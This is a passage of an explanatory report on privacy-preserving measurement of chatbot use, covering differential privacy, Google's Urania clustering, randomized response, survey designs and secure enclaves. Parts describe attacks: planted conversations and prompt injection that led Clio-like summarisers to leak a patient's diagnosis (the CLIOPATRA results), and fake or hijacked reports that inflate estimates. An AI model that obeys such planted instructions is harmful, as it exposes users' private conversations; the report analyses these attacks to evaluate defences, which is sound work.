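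The value of ε means little without the unit it applies to. A provider that offers ε = 4 per user per year protects anyone with more than four flagged messages in a year better than one that offers ε = 1 per message. The US standards agency NIST gives advice on judging such claims in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to Captain Compliance's summary, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the guidelines call for examining ε and δ together with the unit, the algorithm, the system's security and how the provider collected the data.

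A provider can publish ε, δ and the whole procedure without weakening privacy, because differential privacy holds even if an attacker knows them. By contrast, Anthropic hides the number of groups that Clio forms because an attacker could exploit it. With differential privacy, only the random draws have to stay secret, so outsiders have to trust that the provider added the noise it described, unless it supplies a cryptographic proof.

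## Clustering with a differential privacy guarantee

Adding noise can protect a count, but there is no obvious way to add noise to sentences, which are a clustering system's main output. *Urania*, a paper by Google researchers, avoids this problem with a system of the same name. The system follows much the same steps as Clio but reduces each cluster to a noisy tally of words from a fixed list. The model that writes the cluster's description is given only the words with the highest tallies.

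### From conversations to keywords

A language model first condenses each conversation to a summary of up to 20 words, and an embedding program turns the summary into coordinates.

Software then places the cluster centres. In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can shift a centre or even have a centre to itself. Private k-means limits this effect by adding noise. A typical version divides the space into regions, calculates a noisy count and a noisy average position for each region containing many conversations, and uses only those figures to place the centres. The software then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but keeps these assignments secret.

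Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is below a minimum. It draws a random sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. For Marta, these might be "family", "mental health" and "relationships". For each cluster, software counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to every count and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model uses these to write a cluster name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description.

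Noise can also push an empty cluster over the minimum size. Urania then picks the cluster's keywords at random, so a published description may not be about anyone's conversations.

### Why nobody has to trust the summarising model

The model that writes the description can't reveal that Marta's husband was called Tom, because it never receives her conversation or its summary. A planted instruction of the kind that worked against Clio can still mislead the model that picks keywords. But it handles one conversation at a time and can only choose five words from the list, so the planted conversation gets five wrong keywords and other conversations keep the right ones. The noise is large enough to hide any choice of five keywords.

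The published summaries are differentially private with these parameters:

(ε_c + ε_hist + ε_size, δ_c)

Here ε_c and δ_c cover the cluster centres, ε_size the cluster sizes and ε_hist the keyword tallies. The three values of ε add up because each step uses the same conversations. If we ignore the δ term, Marta's conversation can change the probability of a given set of centres by a factor of at most e^ε_c, then that of the sizes by at most e^ε_size and that of the tallies by at most e^ε_hist. Multiplying these gives a combined factor of at most e^(ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist).

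The number of clusters doesn't affect the privacy guarantee, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster and so affects only that cluster's size and keyword tally. Writing the cluster descriptions doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because the model uses only keywords that the noise already protects.

The theorem in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any description, but this limit is loose when ε is large. Knop and Liu therefore overstate the guarantee when they say it makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data, even through prompt injection.

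The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so at a total ε of 5, the limit on privacy loss for someone with 100 conversations is 500. Knop and Liu write that only keywords "common to multiple users" are kept, but the algorithm counts conversations, not users, so one very active person's conversations could fill a cluster.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a way to limit each user's influence in systems with a fixed list of concepts. The software adds up everything a user contributes and scales the total down to a set maximum before adding noise. This is harder in Urania because one person's conversations can move the cluster centres and also affect the sizes and keywords of several clusters.

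### How a word gets onto the list

The theorem takes the keyword list as given. Building the list from private conversations uses more of the privacy budget, and the *Urania* experiments allowed a further ε of 1 for this. The researchers compared four ways to build the list, all with ε_c = 8 and ε_hist = 4. The last column shows how many of the topics found by a non-private version also appeared in Urania's summaries.

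| Method | Source of the words | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Words that are frequent in a private conversation but uncommon elsewhere | 46% |
| Language model | Three to five keywords that a model writes for each private conversation | 59% |
| Public | Public WildChat conversations | 51% |
| Hybrid | The public list, plus words a model adds after reading private conversations | 45% |

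The public list did better than two of the three lists that used private data, with no loss of privacy. The comparison has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

When Urania takes words from private conversations, it keeps only those whose noisy count exceeds a threshold, so it can drop the words for a rare sensitive behaviour. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ and up to five words per conversation, its formula sets the threshold at 89 conversations. A behaviour found in 0.005% of a million conversations has only 50 cases, so a word for it would almost never pass. At 0.15% there would be 1,500 cases, but the model might describe them with many terms, such as "self-harm", "hopelessness" and "crisis". If the cases were spread evenly over 30 terms, each term would have a count of 50, and almost certainly none would pass.

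In the language-model method, several thousand words remain after the threshold, and a model then cuts them to about 200. It is instructed to choose the "most commonly occurring, diverse, and representative words", so a word with 100 uses could be cut in favour of words like "Python" that may have tens of thousands.

A provider could add "suicide" to a public list by hand, but the word might still not appear in any description. At ε_hist = 1, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 keywords, the largest noise value in a cluster is typically around 25. If 20 sampled conversations in a cluster about break-ups mention suicide, a word that nobody used could easily get a higher noisy count. At ε_hist = 5, the largest noise value falls to about 5, but words that describe break-ups could still rank above "suicide".

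### What the tests found

The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared it with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Clio without differential privacy. The totals below include 1 each for the cluster sizes and the keyword list, which came from word statistics.

| ε_c | ε_hist | Total ε | Topics recovered | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
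|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without privacy protection, 91% of topics were recovered. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the first row to 300 in the last, mainly because private k-means found fewer usable centres and put some where there were no conversations. The researchers suspect private k-means systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Rare kinds seem most likely to be lost, since a small group is harder to distinguish from noise.

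*Urania* calls the last row "high privacy", but at ε = 5 an attacker who is 10% confident in a suspicion can still become 94% confident. The clustering had therefore lost most of its topics while the formal guarantee was not yet strong.

The language model judge's preferences are weak evidence of the summaries' quality. When the judge scored the summaries separately out of 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. Its preference also barely changed while the share of topics recovered fell from 72% to 8%, so it is a poor measure of what the summaries left out. In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. Simple-Clio put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that "Russian" was missing from the keyword list. In another conversation, a greeting in Portuguese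 ended up under an AI travel assistant. A word such as "suicidal" could also be lost if it were missing from the keyword list.

*Urania* also tested how well an attacker could tell whether one health conversation was among 100 artificial ones. The attack was weak against both systems, scoring 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against Simple-Clio, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The gap may be due to chance, which typically moves each score by about 0.04 with 100 runs that included the conversation and 100 that didn't. Knop and Liu nevertheless present it as evidence that Urania gives significantly stronger protection.

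*CLIOPATRA* provides a harder test, using planted conversations to extract a patient's diagnosis. Its researchers built a simplified Urania with no minimum cluster size and a public keyword list that contained every possible disease. These are the shares of the attacker's answers that were correct, with four families of models running the system:

| System | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
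| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |

An ε of 25 gives almost no formal protection, but it still helped because the noise put wrong diseases into the descriptions. Neither the attacker nor an honest reader could then tell which diseases were real. A list of 200 general words would leave out most diseases and give this attack much less to extract, but it would also hide those diseases from researchers.

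### Urania on Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on private data. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026), a talk in June, covered the operational challenges of running it. In November, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The conversations came from the first quarter of 2026 and formed roughly 800 clusters, each with at least 50 conversations. Some clusters are quite specific, such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing" and "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

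The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, so a suspicion of 10% could rise only to 10.4%. This seems hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, where clustering had already lost most topics at ε = 5. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference, as it does in OpenAI Signals. If Google had sampled one conversation in 1,000, for example, an ε of about 3.7 within the sample would be enough to meet the 0.04 limit. The guarantee still covers each conversation, not each person, so the limit on ε for someone with 100 conversations is 4, and a suspicion of 10% about that person could rise to 86%.

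Most of the published rates came from fixed questions, not cluster sizes. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked for people in the image. For social and viral images, the answer to that question was yes nearly 80% of the time. Humour and memes were too rare in educational images to register. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check any labels by reading conversations, and they treat the results as evidence of directions and rankings, not precise rates. That may be good enough for images, but estimating a rate of suicidal intent would also require known error rates.

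### Counting known behaviours and finding new ones

A fixed category is much better than a cluster for estimating the rate of a behaviour that can be defined in advance. Urania can publish a cluster's size as precisely as a category's count, but its clusters have the same drawbacks as Clio's. Razeghi notes that such clusters can split conversations about one concept across several clusters and may differ between analyses, so a provider could not use them to tell whether suicidal intent had risen since last month.

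*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by having a model answer factual questions about WildChat using only each system's published output. At ε = 1, the model answered 6% of them correctly from Urania's summaries, 35% from counts of categories chosen in advance and 45% from counts of categories found privately in the data. With the paper's own system, also called SHIP, it reached 63%. Increasing ε to 10 raised the score for Urania only to 7%. Urania was not designed to answer most of these questions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of their answer key may favour SHIP. Still, the questions resemble what an outside party would ask about prevalence.

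Two successors from Google, both published in October 2026, don't use clustering. *CALLIOPE*, from largely the same team as *Urania*, has a model write keywords for each conversation and keeps the ones that pass a noisy threshold. A model turns these into a list of topics and assigns each conversation to one, and the process repeats within each topic. With a small ε, fewer keywords pass and the topics become broader, whereas private k-means starts grouping conversations almost at random. CALLIOPE beat Urania on tests of its topic descriptions, but the two were similar on tests that measured only how coherent the groups were.

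Rare words still fail the threshold in CALLIOPE. SHIP partly solves this by prompting a model to suggest categories that seem to be missing from those that passed. If "anxiety" and "grief" passed, the model might suggest "suicidal thoughts" from general knowledge, without access to any private data. Software can then reclassify the conversations and publish a noisy count for the new category. This helps with rare behaviours covered by the model's general knowledge, but not with new ones.

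Private discovery is worth using part of the privacy budget when a provider suspects that people are using its chatbot in ways no existing category covers, and when enough of them are doing it to stand out from the noise. The provider can run the clustering once on a large sample and study the resulting descriptions indefinitely without any further loss of privacy. It can then write a classifier for anything important and use the rest of its privacy budget for counts. If fewer than about a hundred conversations in the sample show the behaviour, the provider will probably have to learn of it another way, such as from public chats or users' complaints.

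## Randomized response and indirect survey questions

Randomized response alters each answer before anyone collects it, so the provider receives only a label that may be false, whereas Clio, Urania and OpenAI Signals all start from conversations the provider already holds. Warner proposed the method for interviews in *Randomized Response* (1965), four decades before differential privacy, because people often refuse to answer or lie when asked about something embarrassing.

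### Warner's spinner

In one version of the design, the respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to "true" with probability q and to "false" otherwise, and the respondent answers the question truthfully or falsely to match. The interviewer hears a yes or a no without knowing whether the answer is true.

A "yes" can come from a true case who told the truth or from a non-case who did not. With p for the true prevalence:

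yes-rate = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Solving for p gives Warner's estimate:

p = (yes-rate + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q. Here the designer chose q and knows it exactly, so nobody has to read thousands of chats to measure it.

Dividing by 2q − 1 also magnifies the random error. If y is the yes-rate among n respondents, the variance of the estimate is y(1 − y) / (n(2q − 1)²). Replacing y with the expression above splits this into two parts:

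variance = p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q) / (n(2q − 1)²)

The first part is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the spinner and is the same however rare the behaviour is.

The privacy guarantee follows from how much a single answer reveals. A true case says "yes" with probability q and a non-case with probability 1 − q, so a "yes" is q/(1 − q) times as likely from a case. The ratio for a "no" is the same in the other direction. Differential privacy allows a ratio of at most e^ε, which gives

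ε = ln(q / (1 − q))

Researchers call this *local* differential privacy because it protects each person's report, not just a published total. The protection holds even if the collector knows who sent each report.

At ε = 1, q is 73.1%. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) describes an equivalent procedure that is easier to picture. The respondent tells the truth with probability r and otherwise answers according to a fair coin flip, so the reported answer is true with probability q = (1 + r)/2. At ε = 1, the respondent tells the truth 46% of the time and flips a coin the other 54%.

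### Why rare behaviours need so many users

In Warner's own example, half the population has the trait. With q at 0.75, a survey needs about 400 people to reach a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with about 100 if everyone answers a direct question truthfully. Interviewing four times as many people is reasonable to get honest answers.

The price is far higher at 0.15%. Suppose a provider wants a relative standard error of 10%, meaning a standard error of 0.015 percentage points and a 95% range of about 0.12% to 0.18%. If it can count true labels, it needs

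0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 66,600 users

With randomized response at ε = 1, the spinner's part of the variance adds 0.921 to a numerator that was 0.0015:

(0.0015 + 0.921) / 0.00015² ≈ 41 million users

That is about 616 times as many. For a behaviour that 10% of users show, the same relative precision requires 900 users with true labels and about 10,100 with randomized response, which is only about 11 times as many.

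The gap closes as ε grows, but the privacy goes with it:

| ε | Chance that a report is true | A suspicion of 10% can rise to | Users needed at a prevalence of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 4.4 billion |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23% | 41 million |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45% | 8.1 million |
| 4 | 98.2% | 86% | 910,000 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 98% | 177,000 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 81,000 |
| No noise | 100% | certainty | 66,600 |

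*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) uses randomized response to estimate an overall rate from noisy yes-or-no signals. According to the paper, the symmetric design has the lowest variance of any yes-or-no mechanism with the same ε.

If 1,500 of a million users were cases, the provider would expect 269,634 "yes" reports at ε = 1, compared with 268,941 if there were none. The difference is only 693 reports, and chance alone moves the total by about 444, so the estimate would be 1,500 give or take 960. Adding noise to the exact total after collection gives the published figure the same ε with an error of 1.4.

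A company with a billion weekly users could find 41 million of them, but it would struggle to break the result down. In a country with two million users and 3,000 cases, the standard error would be about 1,360 cases.

Estimating several behaviours requires more users than estimating one. Warner suggested a separate randomized answer for each category of an income distribution, but each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. If a provider asks every device about suicidal intent, psychosis and dependence and splits a total ε of 1 equally among the questions, it needs nearly 400 million users. If it asks each device only one of the questions, chosen at random, it needs about 123 million.

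### Where the randomness could go

Randomized response would suit a chatbot that runs on the user's own phone and keeps its history there. A small model on the phone could give the week's conversations a single yes-or-no label, flip it with probability 1 − q and send only the result, so the text would never leave the device.

However, the labels would probably be worse. Cheu and colleagues point out that models small enough for a phone limit the quality of the analysis and can slow the device down. Randomization also does not remove the classifier's errors, and the provider would have to correct for them without being able to read any of the chats.

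Most chatbots run on the provider's servers, where randomized response adds very little protection because the provider also keeps the readable text. Estimates from randomly flipped labels are also far noisier than an exact count with noise added to the total. The one benefit is that someone who stole only the table of labels couldn't be sure whether any person's label was correct.

The remaining option is to use the spinner as Warner intended, in a survey where users answer questions about themselves, which doesn't require their chats.

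### RAPPOR and Apple's system

Companies have used local noise on a large scale, mostly for simpler data than conversations. Google built it into the Chrome browser with RAPPOR, a system published in 2014. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) cites RAPPOR as a use of randomized response to detect security problems.

RAPPOR was designed for browsers that report repeatedly. If a device added fresh noise each week at ε = 1, it would report "yes" in about 38 weeks out of 52 if its true label was always "yes", and in about 14 if it was always "no". These totals would typically vary by only about three, so after a year the collector would know nearly every steady label. RAPPOR therefore had the browser draw a noisy answer once, store it and base later reports on it. This works well for a browser setting that rarely changes, but suicidal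 thoughts come and go, and a change in someone's stored answer can itself show that something in their life has changed.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* described a local system that ran on hundreds of millions of users' devices. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explained how Apple applies the idea to AI features, starting with Genmoji, which makes custom emoji from a typed request. Apple asks participating devices whether they have seen a particular text fragment, such as "cowboy hat". A device may answer truthfully, name a different fragment at random or report no match. Apple sets the amount of noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

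Whole emails are too varied for that, so Apple has a language model write synthetic ones, such as an invitation to play tennis. It sends their embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal of which synthetic email is closest. Apple learns which synthetic emails devices choose most often, then generates variations on them for another round.

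A chatbot company could copy this by sending devices synthetic conversations, some of them about suicide, and counting how often devices chose those. But Apple built the system to find popular requests and hide rare ones, so it is poorly suited to estimating a share as small as 0.15%. The counts could also include conversations about crime novels, if a synthetic conversation about suicide was the closest match. According to Apple's privacy information for Apple Intelligence, participation was still limited in April 2026 to users who had opted in to sharing device analytics, and they may not resemble other users. Apple's description gives no value for ε, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the protection is or how precise the counts are.

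### Shuffling the reports

Local privacy methods lose much of their accuracy because they assume that the collector can see who sent each report. If a separate service removes the senders' identities and shuffles the reports, the analyst sees only a set of yes and no answers in random order. Each person's report is then hidden among everyone else's, so each device can add much less noise.

If each of a million devices sends its true label with probability 99.9% and the result of a coin flip otherwise, about 1,000 devices send coin flips. These add roughly 500 false yeses, with a standard deviation of 22. For an analyst who sees only the total, that variation gives an ε of about 0.3 with δ = 10⁻⁸. An estimate of 1,500 cases would have a standard error of 45, including sampling error, compared with 960 for unshuffled reports at ε = 1.

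The weakness is the shuffling service, because only the device's own noise protects a report before it is shuffled. In this example, that noise gives ε = 7.6, so someone who saw a "yes" before the shuffle would go from a 10% suspicion about Marta to 99.5%. The service must therefore be run by someone who won't share the incoming reports with the provider. Apple uses part of this arrangement, since its reports arrive without an IP address or an identifier that could be linked to an account. Secure aggregation goes further by letting a server compute the total without access to individual reports.

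### Fake reports

The estimate relies on every device running the randomizer, but a modified app can skip it and always send "yes". At ε = 1, the provider divides by 2q − 1, or 0.46, so each report that an attacker switches from "no" to "yes" raises the estimated count by 1/0.46, about 2.2 users. A newly created account that sends "yes" adds about 1.6, because the provider subtracts 0.27 expected false yeses per account before dividing.

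In the sample with 1,500 cases, 693 hijacked devices or about 950 fake accounts would double the apparent rate. The provider couldn't identify them from a single round of reports, because 27% of honest users who aren't cases also send "yes". With stronger privacy, an attacker needs fewer devices. At ε = 0.1, each switched report adds 20 cases to the estimate, so 75 devices are enough.

Shuffling reduces the influence of each fake report because it allows lighter noise. In the example with a million devices, a fake "yes" counts as almost exactly one user. But removing identities makes it harder to notice that one person sent a hundred reports. Fake inputs are also a problem outside randomized response. Cheu and colleagues note that their own system, which uses secure enclaves, does not prevent people from submitting them.

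### Asking users instead

A survey depends on people telling the truth rather than on the provider's classifier, and it can reach people whom a provider's sample often leaves out, such as those who delete their chats or opt out of training. Survey researchers have developed several ways to ask a sensitive question without learning any one person's answer, and most of them don't require a spinner.

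In the unrelated question method, each respondent answers one of two questions, chosen at random. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) asked people to think of an acquaintance's house number. If it began with a digit from 1 to 5, which happens about 78% of the time, they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year.

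*Forced response.* Chance tells the respondent to answer truthfully, to say "yes" or to say "no".

In the crosswise design, the respondent is asked two questions together, for example "Have you told a chatbot that you wanted to die?" and "Was your mother born in January or February?", and says only whether the answers are the same or different. *More than random responding*, which defends this design, stresses that neither reply reveals the respondent's answer to the sensitive question. The estimate uses Warner's formula, replacing q with the share of mothers born in those months (16.2%) and the yes-rate with the rate of "same" replies.

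In a list experiment, a randomly chosen half of the respondents see several harmless statements and report how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a list that also includes the sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages estimates the prevalence of the sensitive trait. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.1, about 10% of people have the trait.

All of these designs add noise, and a typical survey is small. With 2,000 respondents and a true rate of 0.15%, the 95% margins of error are roughly as follows, assuming that everyone follows the instructions and that the number of true statements on the list varies by about one from person to person:

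| Question design | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct question | ±0.17 |
| Unrelated question | ±1.8 |
| Crosswise | ±2.4 |
| Warner's spinner, q = 0.75 | ±3.8 |
| List | ±8.8 |

As Warner argued, indirect designs can still be more accurate if enough people lie when asked directly. Suppose the true rate is 0.15% but half of those affected deny it, so a direct survey finds 0.075%. Randomized response at ε = 1 then has a smaller typical error than the direct survey only with more than about 1.6 million respondents. If the true rate is 20% and half of those affected deny it, just over 100 respondents are enough.

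### Surveys about AI use

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a list design to survey UK undergraduates from an online participant pool in August 2024. Students in two groups reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. Both lists had six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and one list also had a statement about having used AI tools to cheat in the past 12 months. An answer of 7 would have revealed that a student had cheated, so the survey merged the answers 0 and 7 into one option. An estimated 22% of students reported cheating with AI in the 2023/24 academic year, a rate high enough for the list design to detect.

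Newton also describes an earlier survey in Vietnam in which 9.6% of students admitted cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while the list design gave an estimate of 23.7%. List estimates are imprecise, so the gap may not mean that more than half of the students who cheated denied it when asked directly. The main phase of Newton's own survey began with about 300 people in each group, which gives a margin of error of around ±16 points even if the counts have a standard deviation of only one.

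People can also misunderstand the task. Newton's pilot included a list whose only true statement, "I am a living human being", was in fifth place. The right answer was 1, but many participants entered 5, apparently giving its position instead of the number of true statements.

Another indirect approach is to ask respondents about other people. The Hechinger Report describes an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in which 60% said they used AI tools, while 90% thought the average student did. The gap could mean that students hide their own use, overestimate everyone else's, or both. Unlike the randomized designs, this approach provides no formula for estimating prevalence from the answers.

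### When researchers know the true answers

Most tests of indirect questions assume that a higher estimate is more accurate, because people hide embarrassing behaviour and rarely invent it. The Vietnamese result looks convincing under that assumption, but the assumption fails if the design wrongly counts people as having done something they haven't. Höglinger and Jann cite a review of 35 years of research that found randomized response more accurate than direct questions on average, though the review included only six published studies that could compare individual answers on sensitive topics with the truth.

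Höglinger and Jann ran such a comparison with 6,505 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one game, participants rolled a digital die, reported the result themselves, and earned $2 if they reported a six. The survey software recorded the rolls, so the researchers knew who had lied. Later the survey asked participants whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three indirect designs. About 5% had cheated. The direct and unrelated-question versions gave estimates close to that figure, but the crosswise estimate was about 8 percentage points too high. Among people who had not cheated, the crosswise estimate of the cheating rate was 11.9%.

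In a second game, participants privately predicted the roll and then said whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but honest players would win only one time in six, so the excess of reported wins showed that about 25% had cheated. Direct questioning and the unrelated-question and forced-response methods all gave estimates below 5%. The crosswise method came closest, with an estimate of just over 15%, but it detected fewer than 30% of the cheats and wrongly counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Because these errors partly cancelled out, a researcher who knew only the overall rate would have picked it as the best method.

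A simpler test is to ask about things that almost nobody has experienced. In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) asked members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. When the researchers asked directly, none of 548 people reported a donated organ and two of 547 reported Chagas disease.

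Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021), repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss panel, and added a question about dengue fever. The crosswise estimates ranged from 5.2% to 14.7%. The list design did better, with five of its six estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the sixth suggested that 9.6% of the Swiss panel had received an organ. Each student list group had only about 760 people, so a single estimate could easily miss a false-positive rate of 5%. The list design also passed a stronger test that pooled all the questions and both surveys. List experiments have done worse in other studies. One that Wolter and Diekmann cite implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore.

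Careless answers explain part of the crosswise problem. Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to choose "same" or "different", so the formula counts them as half a case. In the Swiss survey, 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, yet fewer than 5% admitted to answering any questions at random. If the true rate is 0.15%, three random clickers per thousand respondents are enough to double the estimate.

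The harmless questions also caused errors. The formula assumed that 19.7% of fathers have a birthday between the 1st and the 6th of a month, but 29.6% of the Swiss respondents who were asked directly said theirs did. Perhaps some didn't know the date and guessed. When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured rates instead, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, but the Swiss panel's only shrank. When a behaviour is rare, even a small error of this kind can exceed its true rate. If the real share of mothers born in January or February is 17.2% instead of 16.2%, the crosswise estimate rises by 1.5 percentage points, ten times the rate of 0.15%.

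Better instructions might help, and Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) tested that idea in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* For suicidal intent, though, the false-positive rate would have to fall from around 10% to a few hundredths of a percent. Even direct questions don't reach that standard. In Höglinger and Diekmann's survey, two people (0.37% of those asked) reported Chagas disease, and between 1.8% and 3% of the Swiss panel answered "yes" when asked directly about each of the three conditions.

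## Running the analysis inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Devices can send it their true data, and the program inside adds noise to the exact total and releases only the noisy result. This is meant to be far more accurate than randomized response, which is imprecise because every device has to distort its own answer, while still hiding the exact total from the provider.

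### What an enclave proves

An ordinary program's data is readable in memory while the program runs, so an administrator of the machine can copy it. In an enclave, the processor encrypts whatever the program writes to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main versions for servers, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

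Encrypted memory would do little to protect Marta if the program inside the enclave sent her words to an analyst, so she also needs to know which program is running. When the enclave starts, the system computes a *measurement*, a short code derived from the firmware, operating system and program. Changing one character of the program produces a completely different measurement. In a process called *remote attestation*, the chip puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key unique to that chip, which the manufacturer certifies as genuine. The report can also show that the program created a particular encryption key inside the enclave. If Marta's phone accepts the report and encrypts her data with that key, only the measured program should be able to read the data.

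A measurement is a long string of digits and letters. It is useful to outsiders only if the provider publishes the program's source code and they can build a program with the same measurement from it. This is hard because compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files. For example, the compiler may insert the date. Developers have to remove all such differences to make the build reproducible.

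Somebody also has to read the code, because a matching measurement shows only that the enclave runs the published program, which may have flaws. Most users never will, and an article in ACM Queue argues that they don't need to if everyone relies on the same public log of approved software. Each audit then benefits all users, even though few organisations can afford to do one.

### One recording through Google's system

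Google first used this approach to find new words that people were typing on Gboard, its Android keyboard (Van Overveldt and Ramage, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, March 2025). In October 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced a version that uses a language model to analyse transcripts from Recorder, a voice-recording app on Google's Pixel phones. Much the same steps would work for chatbot conversations.

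Suppose Marta has turned on "Improve for everyone" in the app's settings and records a note to herself about missing Tom. Google collects only a subset of transcripts, and hers is one of them. Before uploading it, her phone fetches an encryption key and an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process the upload and the limits on what they can do with it. A key service provides the encryption key. It runs in its own enclaves and keeps the matching decryption keys there.

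The phone checks that the key service's software and the access policy both appear in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Marta's phone would reject any policy that was not in the log, so Google can't quietly give it a laxer policy than everyone else's. In the original design, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the phone also checks the policy against the user's own settings. If these checks pass, the phone encrypts the transcript so that Google can't read it, attaches the policy and uploads both to ordinary storage.

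Later, a processing program starts in another enclave and requests the decryption key from the key service. The key service requests an attestation and releases the key only if the program's measurement matches the one in Marta's policy, so a modified program gets no key. Marta's phone never has to check this program directly, which is useful because the program may not have been running when she uploaded her note.

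Inside the enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads the transcript and assigns it a label, such as "note to self" or "reminder". The model handles one upload at a time, and the software resets it after each so that nothing carries over. Several enclaves count the labels, limiting how much any one upload can contribute. A final enclave combines their totals and adds the noise.

Before the result can leave the enclave, the key service has to record that the analysis has used these uploads. Otherwise Google could repeat the analysis many times and average out the noise. Restarting the key service to wipe the record would not help Google, because it would also destroy the decryption keys.

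Google's analyst receives a table of labels and noisy totals. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon's slides for a June 2026 talk, illustrates this with the labels "reminder", "business meeting" and "alien encounter". "Alien encounter" is too rare to pass the threshold, so the system withholds it.

### What the access policy leaves open

According to Cheu and colleagues, the policy fixes ε, δ, the algorithm that adds the noise, the programs that may run and the number of results each upload may contribute to (one in their example). Google supplies the prompt and the model's weights when the analysis runs, and it can change the prompt, and therefore the question, as often as it likes without publishing a new policy.

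This is fine for privacy because the noise would still hide whether Marta was in the data, even if Google asked the model whether the speaker is a night nurse whose husband has died.

This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to check a rate. Suppose Google published that 0.15% of recordings showed suicidal intent. An outsider could confirm that approved software had produced the figure with ε = 1, but not whether the prompt asked about a current plan or any mention of suicide, because the attestation would look the same in both cases. In the study by McBain and colleagues, changing the definition of mental health use changed the rate 23-fold.

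A newer version of the system could close the gap. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same key service to train language models for Gboard. Its access policy contains the full text of the program that will process the data, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. If a provider wrote its prompt into this text, it could not change the prompt without creating a new public policy. However, the design also lets a provider keep secret any step that handles each user's data separately, including labelling, so the provider would have to choose to make the prompt public.

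If the prompt were public and the model open, outsiders could also run the identical classifier on labelled public chats and measure its sensitivity and specificity themselves. Those error rates might not carry over to private conversations, as Anthropic's experience with WildChat suggests, but outsiders can't measure them at all if the prompt is secret.

The limit on uses makes a published figure harder to recheck. If each upload can be used for only one result, nobody can reuse the same data to answer a better question. The provider would have to collect new uploads, or allow a second use from the start and accept more privacy loss. The old uploads also become unreadable once their keys expire, after 30 days in an example from Daly and colleagues. Outsiders can't verify that the keys expire on time, because the key service has no trusted clock.

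### Whether ε = 1 covers an upload or a user

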